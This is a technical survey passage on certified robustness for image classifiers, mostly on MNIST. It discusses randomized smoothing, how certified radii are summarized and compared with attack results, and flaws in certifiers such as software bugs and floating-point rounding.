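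*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to improve accuracy by training a model to choose σ for each image, so that one classifier can use little noise on some images and more on others. The original theorem does not directly cover this because it assumes the same σ for the original and altered images. An attacker's change to the image might also change σ. Jeong and colleagues argued in 2021 that choosing noise levels per image would eventually fail as the number of pixels grows.

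## How certified radii are reported and set against attack results

A certifier run on the MNIST test set returns up to 10,000 radii, one per image, and an attack returns up to 10,000 distances. Papers condense each set into a few numbers, and the choice can determine which of two classifiers looks more robust. Comparing one classifier's certified figure with another's attack figure is harder, because the certified figure is a lower bound on robustness and the attack figure is an upper bound. The comparison can show that the certified classifier is more robust, but not that it is less robust.

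### From 10,000 radii to a few numbers

Papers most often report certified robust accuracy at a few fixed radii. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), for example, uses 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255. Plotting certified accuracy against radius gives a falling curve from which a reader can recover the other summaries. Its height at 1.5 is the certified accuracy at that radius, and the radius where it crosses 50% is the median certified radius. The area under the curve is the average certified radius, with misclassified images counted as zero.

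These summaries can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose one hypothetical classifier certifies all ten images in a test set at a radius of 1.0, while another certifies three of them at 3.8 and has a radius of zero on the other seven.

| Classifier | Average | Median | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten radii of 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Three of 3.8, seven of 0 | 1.14 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

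The second classifier has the higher average, although it offers no protection at all on most images.

In *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023) object to every summary of this kind because an attacker may care about one particular image. A new certificate can raise the whole curve and still give some images a smaller radius than the old one. They compared smoothing certificates image by image and found that the usual formula, σ · Φ⁻¹(p), gives the largest radius mainly when the top two labels share nearly all the votes. Keeping the largest of several valid radii for each image let them certify 9% more images at σ = 1. Choosing the largest radius adds no risk of error if all the formulas start from the same bounds on the vote shares, but repeating the sampling until a large radius turns up does add risk.

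### The trouble with the average

The average certified radius is popular for smoothed classifiers because it needs no choice of radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using it. Their simplest counterexample has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier ignores the image and always gives the same answer, so it is right half of the time and its votes are unanimous. The other gets every image right, with 90% of the votes. Which has the higher average depends on how many noisy copies the certifier takes:

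| Noisy copies | Constant answer | 90% of the votes on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier keeps the larger average radius. At the usual 100,000, its average is 1.9, against about 1.3 for the other classifier. Sun and colleagues prove that the constant classifier's average grows without limit as the number of copies rises. It also grows without limit as σ increases, because a unanimous vote gives a radius proportional to σ and noise cannot change the output of a classifier that ignores its input. On MNIST, a classifier that always answers "7" would average about 0.4 at σ = 1 and about 4 at σ = 10.

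This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. At σ = 1, raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. That adds as much to the average as raising another image from total failure to a 76% share, while raising an image's share from 10% to 45% adds nothing.

This affects how people train networks. Sun and colleagues deliberately built a method that, partway through training, discards the images the network rarely classifies correctly under noise and then concentrates on the easy ones. At σ = 0.5 it discarded a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set and still reached the highest average certified radius in their comparison.

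| Training, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | Average | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Confidence-aware | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Discarding hard images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The curves cross between 0.25 and 0.5. Noise-only training is the better choice for protection at small radii, even though it has by far the lowest average. The MNIST results at σ = 1.0 cross in the same way, with noise-only training ahead at radius zero and far behind at 2.5. The gains at large radii are real, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but the average hides the accuracy lost at small radii. Of the 13 smoothing papers from 2020 to 2024 that they surveyed, ten introduced their own model and claimed a new best result, and seven of those ten relied on the average alone.

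When the number of copies is fixed, they prefer to report the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels instead. This suits a reader who wants the best model for a particular radius, but the resulting curve combines results from different classifiers. On MNIST, confidence-aware training certifies 82.5% of images at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5, and 47.2% at radius 2 with σ = 1.0. The σ = 0.5 network certifies no images at radius 2, and the σ = 1.0 network certifies only 64.0% at radius 1.5.

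When the number of copies varies, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares so that readers can calculate the curve for a different number of copies. Their CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1.0 certifies 36.5% of images at radius 0.5 with 100,000 copies. They calculate that it would certify 31.6% with 100 copies and an error rate of 1%.

### The radius can decide the ranking

Attack results can also rank two models differently by median distance and by accuracy at a fixed radius, because the models' accuracy curves can cross. In the tests by Schott and colleagues, the l-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a median l2 distance of 1.4, compared with 1.3 for the version of ABS that rounds pixels to black or white. At radius 1.5, however, the Mądry network had 35% accuracy and the ABS version had 39%.

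Measuring accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit especially favours a model trained with that limit. The network of Mądry and colleagues was trained with an l-infinity limit of 0.3, and at that limit it kept 88% accuracy while the rounding version of ABS kept 77%. Schott and colleagues point out that a limit of 0.35 would have strongly favoured ABS. They therefore preferred to report the median adversarial perturbation size, and gave accuracies at fixed limits only for completeness.

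The median is also limited, because it describes only the middle of the curve. Two classifiers with the same median can differ greatly at radius 0.5, and the median is of little use to anyone who needs 90% of images to be safe.

### Where 1.5, 1.58, 2 and 3 come from

Of the four radii most often used on MNIST, only 1.58 seems to come with a derivation. Schott and colleagues introduced 1.5 in 2018 without deriving it. In 2019, Croce and colleagues trained networks against l2 changes of up to 2, as did Tramèr and Boneh. Qian and Wegman limited their attacks to 3 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

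For 1.58, Wong and colleagues wanted an l2 ball with about the same volume as the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1, their limit in earlier experiments. They used the conversion

√(d/π) · 0.1 = √(784/π) · 0.1 = 1.58

and called it an overapproximation within a constant factor. The exact answer is easy to check. The l-infinity ball is a cube with sides of 0.2, so its volume is 0.2⁷⁸⁴. An l2 ball of radius r in 784 dimensions has volume π³⁹² · r⁷⁸⁴ / 392!. Setting the two equal gives

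r = 0.2 · (392!)^(1/784) / √π ≈ 1.36

The published radius is therefore 16% too large. Because volume grows with the 784th power of the radius, the ball of radius 1.58 has about 10⁵⁰ times the volume of the cube.

The companion radius for CIFAR-10, 36/255, has a different problem, which is that the calculation seems to have left out the three colour channels. With an l-infinity limit of 2/255, the same conversion gives about 62/255 if d is 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. It gives 36/255 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixel positions. Later papers adopted 36/255 anyway, and the first three radii in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

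Even the correct radius would not make the two threats equivalent. A ball of radius 1.36 has the same volume as the cube but contains almost none of it, because a random point in the cube lies about 1.62 from the centre. The corners lie at 2.8, so an l2 proof needs a radius of 2.8 to cover every l-infinity change of 0.1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) uses this stricter conversion for smoothed classifiers, and the best MNIST result it lists at 0.1 is a certified accuracy of only about 12%.

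A better argument for 1.58 is that it is just under half of 3.24, the smallest distance between images of two different digits. Radii of 2 and 3 exceed half that distance, so 100% robust accuracy may be impossible at those radii.

### Certificates at 8/255

Some recent work uses far smaller radii. In *KAN-Robust-Bench*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) tested Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions instead of using fixed ones such as ReLU. They report l2 certificates at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The largest radius, about 0.031, is equivalent to changing a single colour value in the image by eight levels out of 255.

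At such radii, certified accuracy hardly differs from accuracy without an attacker. For PoolKANNeXt, the best smoothed network on CIFAR-10, it goes from 80.33% at 2/255 to 79.78% at 8/255. An l2 limit of 8/255 is much less demanding than an l-infinity limit of 8/255, a standard one for that distance, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 values by that much, for an l2 distance of 1.74. The benchmark can therefore report, without contradiction, that the same network has 79.8% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 8/255 and about 11.5% accuracy under an l-infinity PGD attack at 8/255.

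The average radii in the benchmark, which reach 1.18 with σ = 0.25 and 64 noisy copies per image, are probably estimates rather than certificates. At the usual error rate of 0.001, 64 unanimous votes can certify a radius of only 0.32, and certifying 1.18 would take nearly six million unanimous votes. Meymani and Razavi-Far describe estimating the vote shares directly and do not mention lower confidence bounds.

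### What makes two figures incomparable

Before comparing two accuracies at "radius 1.5", a reader has to check several other things.

- The pixel scale changes the number. A distance of 1.5 with pixels from 0 to 1 becomes 3 with pixels from −1 to 1, and 382.5 with pixels from 0 to 255. Dividing each pixel by a standard deviation, as many image programs do, changes it again.
- Some papers divide the distance by the number of pixels. Defense-GAN's 0.0051 is almost certainly a distance of 4.0.
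- Small test samples carry sampling error. An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 images is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, and on 100 images by about 8. Li and colleagues ran their slowest attacks on only the first 100 CIFAR-10 images, where their larger network's ordinary accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 72.2% on the full test set.
- Classifiers that can abstain need a scoring rule. Certified robust accuracy treats an abstention as a failure. Some evaluations of detectors treat a rejected adversarial image as a success for the defence, which gives a higher number for the same behaviour.
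- A curve may take the best of several models at each radius. Taking the best of several attacks on each image is legitimate, because one attacker can run them all on one model.

Using the same images for both classifiers removes much of the sampling error from the difference, since an unusually easy sample helps both.

### The rule of comparison

Suppose classifier A has a certified accuracy and classifier B has only an accuracy under attack, both measured at the same radius on the same images. A's robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy, and B's is at most its attacked accuracy. If A's certified accuracy is higher than B's attacked accuracy, A is therefore more robust at that radius. If A's certified accuracy is lower, these bounds don't determine which classifier is more robust.

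The certificate and the attack need not use exactly the same radius. Robust accuracy never increases with the radius, so a certificate at 1.58 also holds at 1.5, and an attack that succeeds within 1.5 also succeeds within 1.58. If A's certified accuracy at 1.58 is higher than B's accuracy under attack at 1.5, A is therefore more robust than B at both radii. Comparing A's certified accuracy at 1.5 with B's accuracy under attack at 1.58 would not show that A is more robust at either radius.

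The table applies this to MNIST models whose results appeared earlier. "First attack" is the first published result, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Model | Radius | First attack | Best later attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity-trained network | 1.5 | over 50 | 12.2 | – |
| ABS | 1.5 | 80 | – | – |
| l2-trained network | 1.5 | 83.4 | 83.6 | – |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 53 | – | 52.1 (exact) |
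| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 1.5 | – | – | 75.5 (exact) |
| Smoothing, confidence-aware | 1.5 | – | – | 82.5 |
| GloRo | 1.58 | 81.9 | – | 62.8 |
| Orthogonal convolutions | 1.58 | – | – | 56.4 |
| Convex relaxation | 1.58 | 67.9 | – | 44.5 |

(The "over 50" follows from the median distance of more than 5 in the original l2 test by Mądry and colleagues.)

Every certified model in the table is more robust than the l-infinity-trained network, including convex relaxation, which has the lowest certificate at 44.5%. The order was undecided while gradient attacks still left the l-infinity-trained network with 88% accuracy. In 2018, the combined attacks of Schott and colleagues settled it by reducing that accuracy to 35%, below the certificate for convex relaxation. The accuracy later fell to 12.2%, which widened the gap. If the proofs are correct, better attacks and tighter proofs can settle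 an open comparison but cannot reverse a settled one.

A comparison of two attack results has no such protection. Qian and Wegman chose the l-infinity-trained network as their l2 baseline because the only paper they knew that tested l2-trained networks had found them less robust to l2 perturbations. But under the FAB attack at radius 2, an l2-trained network has 67.8% accuracy and the l-infinity-trained one has 0.2%.

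The result for ABS is closer. Its 80% accuracy under attack is above every deterministic certificate, so it can't yet be ranked against the prototypes, GloRo or the orthogonal convolutions. Confidence-aware smoothing exceeds the 80% by 2.5 points, but the two figures come from different sets of images. If the attacks on ABS covered 1,000 images, sampling error alone could explain the difference. Certifying and attacking both models on the same images would settle the comparison, as would a better attack that lowered the 80%.

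No model in the table is provably more robust than the l2-trained network, because no certified accuracy exceeds that network's 83.4%. The table also doesn't show that the l2-trained network is more robust than any other model, because that would require a certificate for the l2-trained network.

The rule also applies between certified models. Voráček and Hein's prototypes have an exact robust accuracy of 73.0% at 1.58, which is higher than convex relaxation's 67.9% accuracy under attack. Smoothing also exceeds 67.9%, with a certified accuracy of 71.1% at the larger radius of 1.75. GloRo's certified accuracy of 62.8% is much higher than convex relaxation's 44.5% but still below 67.9%, so these results don't prove that GloRo is more robust than convex relaxation.

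### The gap on a single model

GloRo's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack differ by 19 points. Readers can't see such a gap when a paper reports only one of the two figures. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) reports ordinary accuracy, accuracy under PGD attack and certified accuracy for the same networks, trained on MNIST for radius 1.58. Its best certified accuracy in this setting is 7.5 points higher than that of the earlier methods it compares, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

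A small gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack does not always mean the proof is tight. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' larger network has 58.3% certified accuracy and 64.1% under PGD, a gap of only six points. But the radius is so small (36/255, or 0.14) that neither figure can fall very far below the ordinary accuracy of 72.2%. The attack accounts for 8.0 of the 13.9 points between ordinary and certified accuracy, or 58%. For GloRo on MNIST, it accounts for 15.1 of 34.2 points, or 44%. The two networks differ much less by this measure than by the raw gap.

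The simplest way to test whether a gap comes from a weak attack is to give the attack more computation, as Qian and Wegman did on MNIST. In their CIFAR-10 results at distance 1.5, ten runs of 1,000 iterations reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 8.7%, slightly below the 9.0% after a single run of 10,000, which suggests many local minima. Their own network had 10.1% accuracy in both cases. Unchanged accuracy is still weak evidence that the attack is strong enough if every run uses the same kind of search, so a different kind of attack is a better test than a longer run.

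A researcher can test whether a proof is loose by applying a tighter proof method to the same weights. The network has not changed, so any increase in radius must come from slack in the first proof. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) did this on MNIST by computing a separate Lipschitz constant for the neighbourhood of each image. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times as large as with the crude bound for the whole network. For smoothing, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the simplified formula certifies nothing when the top label has less than half of the votes, but the formula that uses the top two labels can still certify a radius. If the true shares of those two labels are 45% and 20%, the radius increases from zero to 0.36σ.

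Brau and colleagues explain that a radius certified with a Lipschitz constant is usually smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, even when the constant is correct, because the margin rarely shrinks at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. With a margin of 2.5, a certified radius of 1.77 assumes a rate of 1.41. If the real rate in the worst direction is only 0.7, the boundary is 3.6 away. Measuring the gradient of the margin near an image can therefore suggest how far the certified radius falls short, but certifying a larger radius still requires a proof. Brau and colleagues also describe networks designed so that the score equals the distance to the boundary, which would make the certified radius equal to the true distance.

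### A low certificate or a high attack result?

People still have to choose between two classifiers when the rule does not rank them, for example when one has 60% certified accuracy and the other has 80% accuracy under attack.

Accuracy under attack can only fall as attacks improve, and on MNIST it has often fallen far. Someone who must guarantee accuracy within a given radius can guarantee 60% for the first classifier and nothing for the second. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) also addresses the concern that provable classifiers might be inherently inferior. It proves that for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some function with the same boundary has tight Lipschitz certificates. It follows that if images of different classes are at least 2ε apart, some function has perfect certified accuracy at ε. The MNIST digits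 meet this condition at ε = 1.58, but the theorem doesn't show how to train such a network.

A certified figure depends on how easy a classifier is to certify as well as how robust it is. Brau and colleagues stress that the two properties are logically independent. A network can be hard to fool yet impossible to certify, and a linear classifier, which is trivial to certify, may still be easy to fool. Choosing a classifier by its certificate alone can also mean accepting more errors on unaltered digits, of which the convex relaxation network misreads about one in eight.

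The weight an attack result deserves depends on who ran the attacks and how much the attacks differed. PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack gave similar results on the l-infinity-trained network, but both greatly overestimated its robustness because they followed the same uninformative gradients. The 83.4% for the l2-trained network is much stronger evidence because it held up against different kinds of search. That network is probably more robust than the convex relaxation network, which has a certified accuracy of 44.5%, and is the better choice for a user who does not need a guarantee. ABS has a similar attack score but has had less independent testing, so the case for choosing it over a certified classifier is weaker.

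## Checks on the certificates and on what the radius means

A computer program calculates the certified radius, and a certificate can be false if the program departs from the theorem behind it. The code may contain a bug, its arithmetic is rounded, and some methods use an estimate where the proof needs a bound. Even a true certificate guarantees less than a reader may assume.

### A certifier that was wrong about 8,682 images

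Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program published with GloRo. They trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy with no defence, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The two changes cancel, so the network gives the same answers and is just as easy to fool. After enough rounds, the program still reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true figure was at most about 13%.

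The error was in the calculation of spectral norms. GloRo's program uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW and rescales the result to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, which makes no difference to a vector of ordinary length. But if the layer's weights are so small that the multiplication produces a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰, the rescaled vector has length 0.09 instead of 1, and it shrinks further on every round. The computed Lipschitz constant is then too small, which makes the certified radius too large.

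A second bug caused any input with ten equal scores to be certified at every radius. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. Anyone with the network's weights can find such an input by gradient descent.

Even with both bugs fixed, the certified radius could be too large, because power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Take a layer that multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 1, so its spectral norm is 3. Starting from a vector with equal entries, power iteration gives 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces W with WᵀW. Its estimate at each stage is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, with further roots taken to undo the squaring. Starting from W itself, it gives 3.162, 3.009 and 3.0001. Stopping Gram iteration early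 overestimates the norm, which makes the certified radius smaller but keeps it valid.

Their replacement program is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker for code, and calculates with exact fractions. On a normally trained MNIST network, it certified 95.40% at radius 0.3, 0.01 percentage points less than GloRo's program. The bugs therefore make little difference when a network's supplier is honest, but a dishonest supplier could use them to claim robustness the network does not have. The test does not directly check GloRo's 62.8% at radius 1.58, which came from a different network.

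### Adversarial examples in the thirteenth decimal place

Correct code can still give a false certificate because of rounding. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually store a number to about 7 or 16 significant digits. If rounding makes a computed radius slightly larger than the true one, an adversarial example may lie at a distance between the two.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for such examples in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. Their attack finds the direction in which the label changes over the shortest distance, moves the image exactly the certified radius in that direction, and then tries thousands of nearby images that differ only in the last digits of their pixel values. An ordinary attack would almost never find these examples because they occur in such a narrow range.

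They started with linear classifiers, for which the certified radius should equal the true distance to the boundary. They trained one for each of the 45 pairs of MNIST digits and found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 44. For the worst pair, 1 and 5, the attack succeeded on 23.24% of test images. In one example, with pixels from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial example was at a distance of 333.6087764918924. On the 0 to 1 scale, both are about 1.31.

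Those results use the attack's computed distance, which rounding can also make too small. When Jin and colleagues required a guaranteed upper limit on the distance to fall within the radius, they found violations for only 11 of the 45 pairs, and the highest success rate fell to 0.16%. Most of the apparent violations could therefore come from rounding in the computed distance.

For neural networks, they used only the looser test. They first found an adversarial example and then ran a verifier to check whether the network was robust up to exactly that example's distance from the original image, which it never is. The verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a tiny network that separates 0s from 1s. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.83%, on an ordinary ten-digit network with 100 hidden units.

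These are failure rates at the least favourable radius for each image. At a fixed radius such as 1.58, rounding can wrongly certify an image only if its true radius is below 1.58 by less than the rounding error. If the radii of all 10,000 test images were spread evenly between 1 and 2, and every computed radius were too large by a millionth, the expected number of false certificates at 1.58 would be 0.01. Rounding of this size has practically no effect on certified accuracy for networks that were not designed to exploit rounding errors.

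Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not always work, because the size of the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues built an extreme linear classifier, with inputs in the billions, whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds the limits outwards. The lower limit on the radius is then safe to report. On random linear classifiers, this method cut the attack's success rate from about half, under the looser test, to zero.

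### Rounding inside the network

Interval arithmetic protects the radius calculation from rounding errors, but the network's scores are rounded too. Murray studied the effect of rounding in the scores in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using the verified Dafny certifier. The slack in Lipschitz certificates might absorb any such errors.

Murray found false certificates for the naturally trained MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and only for images placed almost exactly on a decision boundary. At radius 0.3, an attack on every certified MNIST test image found no violation.

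The result changed when Murray altered the weights. The altered MNIST network adds a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracts the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are one sixteenth apart, so a value of 2.7 becomes 1,000,002.6875, and further errors build up as the output layer adds the large numbers. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius, with ordinary 8-bit pixels, that the network labels differently.

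A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this, because rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two images are. Murray instead requires

margin > L·ε + E

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself and E limits the effect of rounding on the margin at the image and everywhere within ε of it. On the honest MNIST network, the extra term lowers certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17%. On the tampered one, E is so large that the check certifies nothing. The cost can be much higher elsewhere: on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although measuring the rounding error in advance recovered more than half of the loss. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

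### How noise can reveal the original image

Rounding also causes a problem for randomized smoothing, whose proof relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images being hard to tell apart. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that the last digits of a noisy pixel can reveal which value the noise was added to.

Their simplest classifier takes a single pixel x and checks whether

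(x − a) + a = x

for a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic this is always true. On a computer, it holds for practically every number produced by adding noise to a, but for only 46% of those produced by adding noise to 0. The smoothed classifier therefore gives different labels to a and 0, which are 0.82 apart. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a.

The trick also works on whole images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that gets a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each of them has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company could use such a classifier to pass a robustness inspection if it knew the test images in advance. Voráček and Hein did not try this on MNIST.

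Their repair rounds every noisy pixel to a fixed grid before the network sees it, which removes the telltale last digits, and draws the rounded values directly from random integers. For a CIFAR-10 network, this took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 when the same noise was reused for all images. Certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius in their main comparison. An ordinary network apparently does not learn to exploit the last digits, so the published MNIST results for smoothing are probably close to what a sound procedure would give.

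Jin and colleagues also reported attacks on smoothed MNIST classifiers, but the evidence that rounding caused them is weak. They attacked a network that separates 0s from 1s, with these success rates:

| Noise σ | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack. They point out that it accepts a simple majority of the sampled votes as the smoothed classifier's label, even when the margin is too small to be reliable. It also tries many candidates for each image, so one of them may get the wrong label by chance. The table supports this explanation, because taking more copies reduces sampling error but not rounding error in the pixels.

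### CLEVER and the limits of sampling

Some robustness scores look like certificates but are only estimates, including the ABS radii that depended on an imperfect search. CLEVER, proposed in 2018, estimates how fast a network's output can change near an image. It measures the gradient at many random points nearby and uses statistics to infer the steepest slope. A true upper limit on that slope would give a certified radius, as in the method of Hein and Andriushchenko.

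Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates a bound but does not guarantee it. If an undefended network first rounds each pixel up to one of 255 evenly spaced levels, its gradient becomes zero almost everywhere, and will almost certainly be zero at all the random points CLEVER samples. CLEVER would then rate the network as extremely robust, as if its output were constant, although the rounding has barely changed how easy it is to fool.

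CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase does not have. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, 100,000 random images of 784 pixels have only about an 8% chance of including a pixel on a ramp, so CLEVER would usually miss the slope there, which is a billion times what it would be without the staircase. Rounding inside a computer can have a similar effect by accident, and the score does not show when this happens.

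*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method uses the scores before the softmax, which avoids the vanishing gradients of defensive distillation, and that sampling many points makes the method likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. It accepts that a staircase function needs separate treatment. The reply is reasonable for ordinary networks, where CLEVER may be a useful estimate, but a certificate must also hold for networks designed to defeat it.

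Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but it uses them to estimate the probability of a label. The share of 100,000 votes gives a confidence bound on that probability that holds for any base classifier. CLEVER estimates a maximum, which can lie in a region too small for any practical number of samples to find.

### A certificate for a linearised network

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* uses a valid confidence bound, but applies it to a simplified model in place of the real network. It runs the real network only once per image and assumes that all the layers before the last respond to noise ε along a straight line:

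φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + J·ε

Here φ is the output of those layers and J is the matrix of its derivatives at the image x. With Gaussian noise, the ten scores are then approximately Gaussian too. The method replaces the resulting distribution of probabilities with a simpler Dirichlet distribution and draws 100,000 samples from it. It then treats these samples like ordinary votes and computes the radius in the usual way.

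The paper's main theorem bounds the difference between the Gaussian model and the Dirichlet distribution, but no theorem in it bounds the error of the linear approximation. The radius calculation accounts for neither error. The linear approximation is also doubtful at this scale, since it is accurate for small changes, but the noise on a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5 has an l2 norm of about 28.

The paper's own results suggest that the error is large. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained without noise, standard smoothing certified 8.4% of images at radius 0 and none at radius 1. The paper reports 85.4% and 75.2% for the new method. If the same network produced both sets of results, as seems to be the case, most of the new certificates must be false. A valid bound above ½ means that the network gives the right label to more than half of the real noisy copies, and 100,000 runs of the network would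 normally confirm it.

The radii are therefore estimates without the guarantee of standard smoothing, though the method is up to 494 times faster on small devices. The tests cover CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so none of the MNIST figures depend on this method.

### Wrong labels with large radii

A certificate can be sound even when the prediction is wrong. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) exploits this in its Shadow Attack, which makes large but visually subtle changes to an image so that the classifier gives it the wrong label and certifies that label at a large radius. Someone who took a large radius as a sign of correctness would trust these mislabelled images.

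The attack does not contradict any certificate, as the paper acknowledges. If two images have different labels, their certified neighbourhoods cannot overlap, since a point in both would need two labels. For example, if a clear 7 has a certified radius of 1.0 and an altered version labelled 1 has a radius of 1.5, the two images must be at least 2.5 apart. An attacker who wants a larger false certificate must therefore make a larger l2 change to the original. The attack works because a large l2 change can still be hard to notice.

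A certificate is less useful when the correct label is unknown. A radius of 1.5 around an incoming image means that no further change of up to 1.5 will alter the classifier's prediction, but someone may already have altered the image. Certified robust accuracy is less likely to be misread this way, because it is measured on unaltered test images whose correct labels are known.

Certificates can also help an attacker find closer adversarial examples. The attacker can skip the region inside the original image's certified radius, since it contains no adversarial examples. If an adversarial example 3.0 away from the original has a certified radius of 0.4, the attacker can move it almost 0.4 back towards the original and be sure that it stays misclassified. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) introduces an attack that uses certificates. It produced the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than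 comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%.

These adversarial examples all lie outside the original image's certified radius, so they can lower the accuracy under attack but not the certified accuracy. Keeping the radii secret would not help much against a white-box attacker, who can compute them from the model.

### Other images and other changes

Certified robust accuracy describes the images in the test set. As an estimate for new images from the same source, a figure of 82.5% on 10,000 images has a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points either way. It may be much further off for digits written with a different pen, scanned by another machine or cropped less neatly. A user can still compute a certificate for each new image, and its radius is as valid as any in the test set, but nobody can compute in advance whether the predicted label is right.

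The restriction to l2 distance excludes many changes that a person would hardly notice. If a 1 is drawn as a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels high and two wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white. The l2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, so a certificate at radius 1.58 does not cover this shift, even though the digit looks the same. Dimming a stroke of 100 white pixels by a fifth moves the image by 2.0, which is also outside the radius. A rotation of a few degrees can easily move it farther.

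A high certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58 is weak evidence about how a classifier handles careless handwriting or a crooked scan, because a proof for one set of changes is not meant to cover another. An evaluation that uses only l2 attacks has the same limitation. Other sets of changes can have their own proofs. Voráček and Hein mention certificates based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move across the image, and on distances designed to match human perception.

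### When the label ought to change

A radius can also be too large. Robust accuracy assumes that every image within the radius still shows the original digit. If a change of that size can make a 4 look like a 9 to a person, a classifier that still predicts "4" is wrong, and the certificate guarantees the error. Researchers call this excessive invariance.

Groups led by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen in 2019 and Florian Tramèr in 2020 created MNIST images of this kind and asked people to label them. People read some of the images as a new digit while robust models kept the old label, and the models tested in 2020 included one with certificates. Both groups limited the changes in l0 or l-infinity distance, which can allow much larger l2 changes, so their results do not show how often this happens at an l2 radius of 1.58.

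The two closest MNIST images of different digits are 3.24 apart in l2 distance. As one fades into the other along a straight line, a person stops seeing the first digit at some point, and starts to see the second at that point or later. At least one of these changes happens within 1.62 of the original image of that digit. A classifier that is stable around both images at a radius of 2 or 3 therefore has to disagree with people somewhere.

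That argument concerns a single pair, and most digits are further from the nearest digit of another class. Attacks on ABS, at a median distance of 2.3, mostly produced images that look like something between two digits. This suggests that some label changes at distances of 2 to 3 are reasonable, although the evidence does not come from a labelling experiment.

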